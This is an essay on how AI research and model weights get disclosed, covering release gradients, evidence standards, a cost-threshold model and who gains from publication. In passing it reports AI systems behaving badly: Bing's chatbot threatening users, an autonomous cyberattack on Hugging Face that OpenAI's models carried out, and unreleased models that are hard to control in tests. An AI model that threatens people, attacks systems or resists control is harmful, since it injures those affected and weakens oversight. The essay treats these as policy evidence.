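# The evidence behind norms for disclosing AI research and models

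## What can be disclosed, to whom, and by what kind of rule

A disclosure norm is a shared rule, formal or informal, about what AI research or model information people make known, to whom and when. A graduate student follows one when she posts her code alongside a paper, as does a company that lets outsiders use a model through a website but not download it. Legislatures have begun to write some of these rules into statute. Deciding what to disclose is difficult largely because research that has been held back can still be published later, but nobody can recall it once it is out. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, observed that this favours caution, but that too much caution would keep useful technology from spreading.

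The models discussed here are programs built around a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training the model on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and, with some skill, change it.

### The parts of a disclosure

A developer can publish some parts of this work and keep others:

- an idea, such as a new training method described in words
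- a result, meaning the news that something works and how well
- code, including the programs that carry out the training
- data, both what the model learned from and what the developer tested it on
- the weights
- training details, such as the model's architecture (its internal design), the amount of computation, and where the data came from
- safety test results, with or without the methods behind them
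- flaws that a model has found in other people's software or mathematics

Each of these can be disclosed to different degrees. Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, points out that code for training on one graphics processor is much less useful to a malicious actor than code for training across hundreds. A team can release a small dataset so that others can check its results, and withhold the full one. Sometimes the announcement itself is the sensitive part, presumably because rivals learn from it that the result is possible.

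*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system by their most obvious use: access to the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, and material that helps them build a copy. These groups overlap. An auditor looking for bias wants the original training data, and so does a competitor or a fraudster who wants a similar model. Developers may withhold data because of intellectual property or the privacy or consent of the people in it, and training code because of competition or fear of misuse. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of criteria for how complete a release is, sets a stricter standard than most developers follow. It requires the datasets, while describing data as the element that developers most often withhold.

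### Audiences and timing

The public is only one possible audience for a disclosure. A developer can give access to a model, dataset or finding only to vetted users, or only through a service it controls, which is known as managed access. It can also report a weakness to other developers, whose models may share it, or to a government, which may have the authority to act and the means to keep the information secret.

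Computer security has a settled practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. The practice fits some AI research badly. Someone who finds a bug in Microsoft's software can report it to Microsoft, but Partnership on AI notes that a new way of making realistic fake video exploits a weakness in the human visual system, which nobody can patch. The discoverer could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and checking the claims takes resources and invites complaints of gatekeeping.

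A developer can also choose when to publish. Partnership on AI distinguishes a delayed release, which waits until safeguards are in place, from a timed release, which has a date announced in advance, and an "evented" release, which waits for an outside trigger, such as another group coming close to the same result. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model or finding in steps, with time between them to look for harm. During a delay, a competitor may launch a similar system without the safeguards, and a researcher may lose credit for the discovery. One proposed way to protect credit is to publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short fingerprint computed from its text. When the paper comes out, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the work existed at the earlier date. These methods make misuse harder and delay it, but Partnership on AI acknowledges that none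 of them guarantees that harmful use never happens.

### From fully closed to fully open

The usual classification of release methods comes from Solaiman, who examined how developers released their systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the methods on a gradient with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
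| Gradual or staged | More access at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API (a connection for other programs) | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes some adjustment of the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

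Further down the table, outsiders can examine the system more thoroughly and the developer has less control over it. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for suspicious use, limit the number of queries and cut a user off. Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer can do none of this, and users can weaken or remove the content filters. Hardware is then the main limit on use, since a large model will not run on an ordinary computer.

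Limits on access do not always hold. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights twelve days later. Researchers at EleutherAI worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Solaiman also doubts that vetting works well for downloads, because researchers share files within their own circles, though she still counts it as a barrier.

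Staged release has no fixed place on the gradient, because it is a schedule that can end at any level of access. GPT-2's ended with the model available for download. More seriously, a single line hides the fact that developers are often open about one thing but not another. A developer can release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, while disclosing almost nothing about how it made the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computation, testing and use. The average was about 40. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, while two others, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Knowing that a model is "open" is therefore little help in working out whether outsiders can judge its safety.

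### Habits, conference rules, company policies and laws

The weakest kind of rule is a habit that colleagues enforce with praise and disapproval. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers about these habits in autumn 2019. 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents favoured openness in general, though 59% agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publication. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and the answers predate every model now in use, so the percentages show only what these respondents thought in 2019. The gap between support for sharing methods and support for sharing models is wide enough that it would remain even with considerable sampling error.

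Conferences and journals can enforce their rules more strongly, because they can reject papers. Many of their rules favour disclosure. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that the Nature journals expect authors to provide code and data, and that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, adopted an explicit policy on submitting code in 2019. Other rules make authors consider harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, another leading conference, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) welcomed the requirement but warned that such statements would be harmful if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

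Company policies, on which academic habits have little influence, determine most of what the public learns about the strongest models. The metascientist John Ioannidis and his team studied all 317 AI companies privately valued at more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, as 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, which many of these firms prefer, so it probably overstates how little they disclose. Part of the explanation is commercial, since an AI company usually gains little by publishing, whereas a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent.

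Laws are the most binding kind of rule, and both the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act contain disclosure duties. Some arrangements fall between law and policy, such as the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

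Someone who follows one of these rules may break another. Partnership on AI gives the example of a team that decides it would be irresponsible to publish its training data, and then loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public. Funders can create the same conflict if a grant requires open publication and the risk becomes apparent only halfway through the project.

### Causal claims and value judgements

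Some norms call for withholding what would help attackers, while others call for publishing what outsiders need to judge whether a system is safe. Both combine a claim about cause and effect with a judgement about what matters more, and evidence can test the claim but cannot settle the judgement.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they are not publishing their methods. Withholding the methods makes sense only if publication now would help attackers more than it would help the people replacing the weak systems, and if hostile researchers will not find the same thing first. The companies themselves doubt the second condition. They note that American laboratories are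 not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy helps only for a limited time, and how much it helps depends on how quickly everyone moves to safer standards. The two companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Evidence could, in principle, inform all of these judgments. But people who agree on every probability could still disagree about how much protection for private communications justifies leaving other cryptographers unable to check the finding.

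One possible norm would require companies to publish how much the questions used to test their models overlap with the training data. Companies report how their models do on tests of ability and risk, but if the questions were in the training data, a good score may mean only that the model memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap. The norm assumes that outsiders would judge models more accurately if they had the figures, which an experimenter could test by giving them to some evaluators and not to others. Whether better public judgement is worth the loss of a commercial secret is again a matter of values.

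Keeping the claim and the judgement apart matters because a self-interested party has reason to blur them. An organisation can overstate a danger to justify secrecy it wants for other reasons, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that developers be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that others can criticise their reasons. That criticism depends on outsiders being free to speak. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

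### From open papers to models held back

Early leaders of machine learning deliberately built a culture of openness, in which researchers shared their work so that others could evaluate it and the field could advance. OpenAI departed from this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but released only a small version for fear that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some observers admired the caution, while others accused the company of fear-mongering to attract attention and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Several groups still followed its example. The programmer Connor Leahy, who had independently rebuilt the full model, decided not to publish his copy, to help responsible norms develop. In Solaiman's timeline, closed and limited releases of language models become more common from then on, especially for large companies'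 more powerful models.

The technical report became more closed too. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and the computation used to train it. The average score in Wan and colleagues' transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, which may explain part of the fall, but some firms did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. As of December 2026, the strongest models the public can use are closed. The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, and a newer estimate in its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Companies also have models they have not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees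 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources describe these models as far more powerful than anything on sale and hard to control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of the difference in power, since a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

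## How much evidence a disclosure norm needs

Disclosure norms have to be written on partial evidence. A company deciding whether to keep a model for internal use faces this problem, and so does a legislature deciding whether companies must publish their safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) says that clear evidence may arrive too late to be used.

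Evidence about AI also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025 and put the best open-weight models up to a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first months of 2026. A norm based on a one-year lag would have been wrong almost as soon as anyone adopted it.

The dilemma alone favours neither secrecy nor openness. People disagree about how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts, and about who has to produce it.

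### The case for demanding good evidence

After vetoing a bill on advanced AI models in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern such models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a broad view of evidence in the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Medical researchers can rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too young for that, so the report also accepts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It points out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode, so policy can be evidence-based in this sense before anyone is hurt.

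Policymakers have been advised to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little if a search engine finds the same explanation. This test rules out many weak arguments for secrecy, but it can also understate risk that builds up gradually. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. This can go unnoticed if a developer compares each new model only with the last one on the market, because the baseline rises with each release and no single release looks dangerous.

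Since the evidence is thin, Bommasani and colleagues want policy to produce more of it. Companies would publish where their data comes from, how they handle safety and security, what they test before release and what effects their models have afterwards. Legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers would help reveal what companies don't disclose, and a system for reporting adverse events would record harms that appear only when models are in use. Advocates of this approach also want outside testers to state who paid them and whether they could publish unfavourable results. They want governments to strengthen defences that would help with or without AI, such as requiring companies that sell biological materials to check their customers.

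More evidence does not produce agreement on its own. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the conference received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet evidence on basic questions, such as what people use models for, remains scarce. He proposes that NeurIPS run a process modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, and where they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges. This would be useful for disclosure norms, where a company and its critics can each cite their own experts. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this, though industry's critics are less likely to be satisfied with them.

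### When the standard blocks the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but object to making it a condition of every rule. They criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, several of whom later worked on the California report. The article called for a high standard of evidence about risks before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy, and set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible interventions, and a blueprint matching responses to conditions. Casper and colleagues found these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to act on, since nobody could say when researchers had reached them.

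Their main objection is that the standard can be self-defeating. Lawmakers who wait for more evidence before requiring companies to reveal what they know may never get enough evidence to act. Disclosure norms are especially prone to this problem, because the evidence needed to judge a norm is often among the things the norm lets people withhold.

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is lopsided for several reasons. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A model trained not to make hostile remarks about a group of people may still describe its members in subtly biased ways. Unprecedented harms leave no record before they first occur. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions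 before the tenth ended in disaster. Researchers also come from a narrow range of backgrounds and have narrow interests. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis by Birhane and others of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found far more concern with performance than with ethics or users' rights.

These biases favour different sides in an argument about disclosure. Selective reporting by companies probably hides harm. But the benefits of openness are also hard to measure, because when an outsider finds a flaw and a developer fixes it before anyone exploits it, almost nothing shows up in the statistics.

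### Tobacco, oil and the call for more research

Casper and colleagues give most weight to industry's influence on research. They present unattributed quotations from a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress about tobacco, a scientist's 1990 argument against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill. The people quoted all ask for better evidence before anyone acts, and a reader would struggle to tell which quotation is about which subject. In the tobacco and climate debates, companies used such calls to delay regulation long after it was needed. Casper and colleagues also report that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies.

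The resemblance is limited evidence of bad faith, because an honest scientist who thinks a rule is premature will use much the same words as a lobbyist trying to delay it. The tobacco and oil companies also kept existing evidence from the public, which was worse than asking for more research. Bommasani and colleagues also describe both cases and conclude that outsiders must be able to verify what an industry says about its own products. They add that they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks. A better way to judge people who call for more evidence is by whether they will release the evidence they have.

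One part of the suspicion, that companies bury regulators in technical material, can be checked directly. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. If the suspicion were right, companies' comments should have cited the most sources. After adjusting for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the flow of information.

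That is good evidence about a narrow channel. A count of citations doesn't show what a company left out, and the data don't cover private lobbying or research funding. Casper and colleagues worry mainly about how evidence is produced, well before anyone writes to a regulator.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because it produces the missing evidence with little burden. For example, a company that is needlessly required to register a large model only has to do some extra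 paperwork.

They list 15 objectives, all of them process rules. The first is for governments to set up institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems. Nine more are duties to document. Developers of the most advanced systems would:

- register them with the government
- describe their basic features and intended uses
- assess their risks internally
- have an independent party assess the risks too
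- report their plans for reducing those risks
- monitor and report on use after release
- document their security measures
- document the computing power they use
- document any procedures for shutting a system down

The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and the authorities would see full ones. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies. The last three objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully enacted nine of the fifteen objectives, while the United Kingdom and the United States had only the institutes.

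The documents have to be compulsory because companies have a reason not to write them. Casper and colleagues quote a legal warning to businesses that an opposing lawyer may later show a jury an engineer's email reporting a possible design fault. Without a duty to document, some of the evidence will never exist. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that such duties are a slippery slope towards heavier regulation by arguing that any later rule would come from lawmakers persuaded by the new information.

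The line between process and substance is harder to draw for disclosure than for food. A ban on releasing open weights is clearly substance and a duty to file a risk assessment is clearly process, but a duty to publish the full methods of a test for dangerous abilities is harder to classify, because it would inform outside scientists and might also give attackers a list of things to try. Redaction solves part of this problem, though someone then has to check that the company is hiding dangerous details and not embarrassing ones. Withholding a model also limits later evidence, a drawback that Casper and colleagues do not include. If nobody outside the company can examine the model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company was right to withhold it.

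### Who has to prove what

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. Licensing and liability rules would favor closed developers, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers controls how people use it and can comply more easily than an open developer can. Restrictions could also deprive users of the weights, which let them inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it and keep their data to themselves. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The model is also seldom the only place to stop an attack, since banks can block payments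 and laboratory suppliers can refuse orders.

One premise of the commentary was that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. "Negligible" is no longer a fair description of what the best models could do for a hacker. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. This does not show that governments should restrict open weights.

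The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which *Regulating AI* (2026) describes as requiring those who promote a technology to show benefits that justify its spread. The paper discusses the principle after examining policy reports from US states, whose writers mostly treated AI as inevitable and hardly considered slowing it down. The principle gives no clear answer on disclosure, because the answer depends on which act counts as risky. If the risky act is publishing the weights, the open developer has to justify it, but if it is running a powerful model that no outsider has examined, the company that keeps its model secret has to justify that.

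Both defaults matter less for process rules than their supporters suggest. AI Frontiers would accept independent testing before release, disclosure of the findings to government institutes, and a written justification for the decision. These measures are close to several of the 15 objectives. The serious disagreement is over how likely harm must be before a developer should withhold something or a government should require it to.

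### A threshold for restricting

A simple inequality makes the answer explicit. Restriction is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that disclosure causes serious harm, L is the size of the loss, r is the share of that loss that restriction would avert, and C is the cost of restricting, including lost research and competition. L and C must be in the same units. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the threshold: restrict if p is greater than C / (L × r).

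Suppose L is 500, r is 0.3 and C is 6. If the harm were otherwise certain, restriction would avert 150 units of loss, so the threshold is 6 / 150, or 4%. The threshold changes a lot when L, r or C changes.

| Case | L | r | C | Restrict if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 0.3 | 6 | 4% |
| Loss ten times larger | 5,000 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Loss ten times smaller | 50 | 0.3 | 6 | 40% |
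| Others will soon publish the same thing | 500 | 0.03 | 6 | 40% |
| A cheaper restriction, such as vetted access | 500 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1% |

No single standard of proof fits every disclosure. Two people who agree on how likely harm is can still reach opposite conclusions if one imagines a costly fraud and the other a pandemic. The fourth row shows why a terrible loss does not by itself justify secrecy. If someone would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a case known as counterfactual possession, r is small and withholding achieves little. The same reasoning applies to norms that require publication, where p is the chance of harm from secrecy, r is the share of that harm publication would avert, and C is the cost of publishing.

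The inequality is easy to abuse. Anyone can justify almost any restriction by choosing a large enough L, or reject it by including the future of free inquiry in C. To guard against this, each side should have to explain how the loss would happen and give a range for every figure, which would at least show where they disagree.

AI Frontiers suggests a further factor, confidence in the estimates, so that a low-confidence estimate of a 10% chance of harm might count as 3%. In the starting case, that would change the decision from restricting to releasing. This is a mistake as a general rule, because low confidence means the true figure could be higher as well as lower. A discount makes sense if shaky estimates of danger tend to be too high, perhaps because the people making them profit from secrecy, but then the correction should be made to p itself, with the reason stated.

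The same arithmetic can be used to value evidence. Suppose that, in the starting case, there is a three-in-four chance that p is 1% and a one-in-four chance that it is 10%. The average is 3.25%, below the threshold, so the developer should release the model, with an expected avoidable loss of 4.875 units. Now suppose a test could first reveal whether p is 1% or 10%. At 10%, the developer would restrict the model, with a loss of 6 units, and at 1% it would release it, with an expected loss of 1.5. The average loss falls to 2.625 units, so the test is worth up to 2.25 units. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that a rule requiring testing can be worth having when the evidence does not yet justify a restriction. Such a rule is worth nothing, however, if the developer would release the model whatever the test found.

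### Does irreversibility favour waiting?

Crootof argues for caution because a developer can publish later but cannot unpublish. This holds in practice for model weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy. A developer who discovers a flaw also cannot make everyone install the corrected version.

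Delaying a release can be better than releasing at once even when p is below the threshold, because the developer can decide after more evidence comes in. Suppose the developer of the same uncertain model can hold it back for a year, at a loss of 1 unit, after which the true value of p will be known. If the model proves dangerous, the developer keeps it restricted, for a total loss of 6. If it proves safe, the developer releases it, and the total loss is 2.5, with 1 from the delay and 1.5 from the remaining risk. The average loss is 3.375, compared with 4.875 for releasing at once.

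The objection to waiting is that restrictions tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. Let q be the chance that the developer or the government lifts the restriction once the model proves safe. If they never lift it, waiting leads to a loss of 6 in every case, which is worse than releasing now. The average loss from waiting is 6 − 2.625q, which is lower than the loss from immediate release only if q is above about 43%. Even if q were 100%, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the loss from the year's delay exceeded 3 units.

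There is little evidence about q. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had made a similar request about Anthropic's Fable 5, and those restrictions ended too. But these were commercial products, and their makers had strong reasons to press for release. Few people have a comparable interest in releasing a withheld dataset or an unpublished method, so q is probably lower for most research.

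Lifting a restriction doesn't undo its effects either. According to AI Frontiers, if open models stay behind the best closed ones, businesses and public agencies will come to depend on a few companies that they cannot inspect. Bommasani and colleagues find a similar pattern in the history of the internet, where early technical decisions persisted after their risks became apparent. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for a short delay with a purpose, but a poor one for an indefinite delay. It helps to set an expiry date or make an if-then commitment (a promise to take a stated measure if stated evidence appears), because both raise q.

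### What medicine's grading system offers

All of these calculations need an estimate of p, and estimates differ in quality. Medicine has a standard way to express this, the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which public health officials use to decide what evidence may inform policy. Bommasani cites it as an example of the maturity that AI policy lacks.

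Under GRADE, a panel considers all the studies of one outcome, such as deaths within a year, and rates its certainty about the effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five faults: studies open to bias, conflicting results, indirect evidence (for example because the patients differ from those the panel cares about), imprecise estimates, and signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the effect appeared even though the likely biases would have hidden it.

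A similar ladder for disclosure should apply equally to claims that publication is dangerous and claims that it is useful. Two kinds of study would sit near the top. An uplift trial is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with an AI model and without it. A natural experiment is an event, such as a leak, that changes access for some people and not others and so lets researchers estimate its effect. One possible version is this:

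| Starting grade | Claim: releasing this helps attackers | Claim: publishing this helps outsiders judge safety |
|---|---|---|
| High | Several randomised uplift trials on realistic tasks | Several randomised trials giving the information to some evaluators and not others |
| Moderate | A natural experiment with a good comparison group | The same, for example when one company opens its records and a similar one does not |
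| Low | Tests of the model alone, or comparisons with past technologies | Case histories of outsiders finding faults |
| Very low | A developer's unsupported statement | A general appeal to the success of open-source software |

GRADE's reasons for marking evidence down apply to disclosure research with little change. A trial that uses students in place of experienced attackers provides indirect evidence, and so does a test of last year's model. A company that publishes only its reassuring results biases the evidence, as unpublished drug trials do. It would also be sensible to mark down any study that does not compare the model with existing tools, since it cannot show marginal risk. Evidence should gain credit if someone with the opposite interest has replicated the result, or if the researchers recorded their prediction in advance.

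The analogy with medicine is weakest for the worst harms. Doctors can observe thousands of patients, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so the strongest kinds of evidence will stay unavailable for the largest values of L. The nuclear weapon example suggests that theory can sometimes substitute for trials, but physicists had a theory that had passed many precise tests, and no comparable theory yet predicts what people will do with a new model. An evidence grade of "very low" therefore means that p could lie almost anywhere in a wide range, not that p is small.

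Panels using GRADE rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. They weigh benefits, harms, costs and patients' values, and in special cases, such as a life-threatening illness, they may strongly recommend a treatment despite weak evidence that it works. A panel on AI disclosure could likewise rate the quality of the evidence of danger as very low and still recommend holding a model back for six months, because the possible loss is large and the delay would do little harm. Publishing both ratings would let a critic accept the panel's assessment of the evidence but challenge its recommendation.

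## Working out who gains from a disclosure

Using the inequality in the last section requires estimating how likely serious harm is and how much of it restriction would avert. Both depend on who would use the information and what they could have done without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list factors that affect the offence-defence balance of knowledge, meaning whether disclosing it helps those who would cause harm more than those who would prevent it. Later work still builds on this list.

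Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, defended publishing his own team's model in full, arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these ideas apply to AI, because many misuses of AI lack the quick fix that most software flaws have.

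### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, in which attackers would have had the knowledge even without the publication. They might discover it independently or get it from other attackers. People who defend publication on this ground tend to pick the most capable attacker, such as a state agency with its own AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe want to count all attackers, most of whom have no such staff.

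Attackers also need to be able to understand and apply what they read. Some never read research papers, and others lack the money, equipment or know-how to apply them. But attackers can sometimes learn from defensive work. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to help develop protection against them. When the team filtered Grover's output through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A forger with a free copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

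### What defenders gain

A warning is also of little use to defenders who already know about the danger or would soon discover it themselves. Companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers, may well make the discovery before any attacker does.

Knowledge protects people only if it leads to a working defence, so Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread. Sometimes no effective solution exists. For example, a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. In other cases, the solution is too expensive for most people. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system and replace the locks.

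### The Goldilocks zone

Publishing a finding most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". More capable attackers would have found it anyway, and less capable ones cannot use it.

Who gains from a disclosure depends on what the researchers release. A strong insight is most useful to skilled groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

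Let a be the chance that an attacker would have the ability within a year even without the release, and let u be the chance that an attacker who would not have it could use the release. The attacker's gain from publication is then (1 − a) × u. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Would have it anyway | Gain from the paper alone | Gain if code is added | Gain if weights are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
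| State agency | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Skilled criminal group | 20% | 24% | 56% | 76% |
| Lone fraudster | 0% | 0% | 5% | 60% |

For example, the criminal group has a 30% chance of being able to use the paper alone, so the paper adds 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Withholding the weights makes the most difference to the lone fraudster and none to the state agency. But if only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, the agency's chance of having it anyway might fall to 10%, and the paper alone would then add 90%.

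*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows that the same reasoning works for defenders. If a model would be equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it adds more to the side that would have taken longer to get a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes so much faster that release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Commey also warns that a model people can download isn't necessarily one they can use. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from China, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which puts it beyond most small organisations on either side.

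The most capable actors may need very little information to gain from a disclosure. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to help others repeat it.

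A harmless example comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the field's most famous open problems. They ran an unreleased model on all the open problems in the same series, and about 88 hours later it had solved the one about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The rumour contained no method and was partly wrong, since the mathematicians behind it had solved a related problem. Few others could have used it, because the group that solved the problem had around 10,000 AI agents working at once. OpenAI also had a much stronger model than before, so the rumour may only have led the company to make an attempt sooner than it otherwise would have.

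### A paper on voice cloning

Suppose a university team can clone a voice from three seconds of recorded speech, while existing services need a minute. The team is considering publishing the paper, the code and the weights. The obvious misuse is fraud. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone.

| Question | Plausible answer | What would settle it |
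|---|---|---|
| Would attackers discover the method themselves? | A few skilled groups would | Data on the tools fraudsters use now |
| Would they share it? | Yes, probably by selling it | Data from criminal marketplaces |
| Could they use it? | Most could with the weights, few with the paper alone | A trial in which novices try to clone a volunteer's voice |
| Do defenders already know the danger? | Banks do, many families do not | A survey |
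| Could defenders use the paper? | Firms that build detectors could | Tests of detectors trained on the method |
| Would more people work on defences? | Some would | A forecast based on similar papers |
| Does a solution exist? | Partly: calling back on a known number, or automatic detection | Data on error rates, and judgement about monitoring calls |
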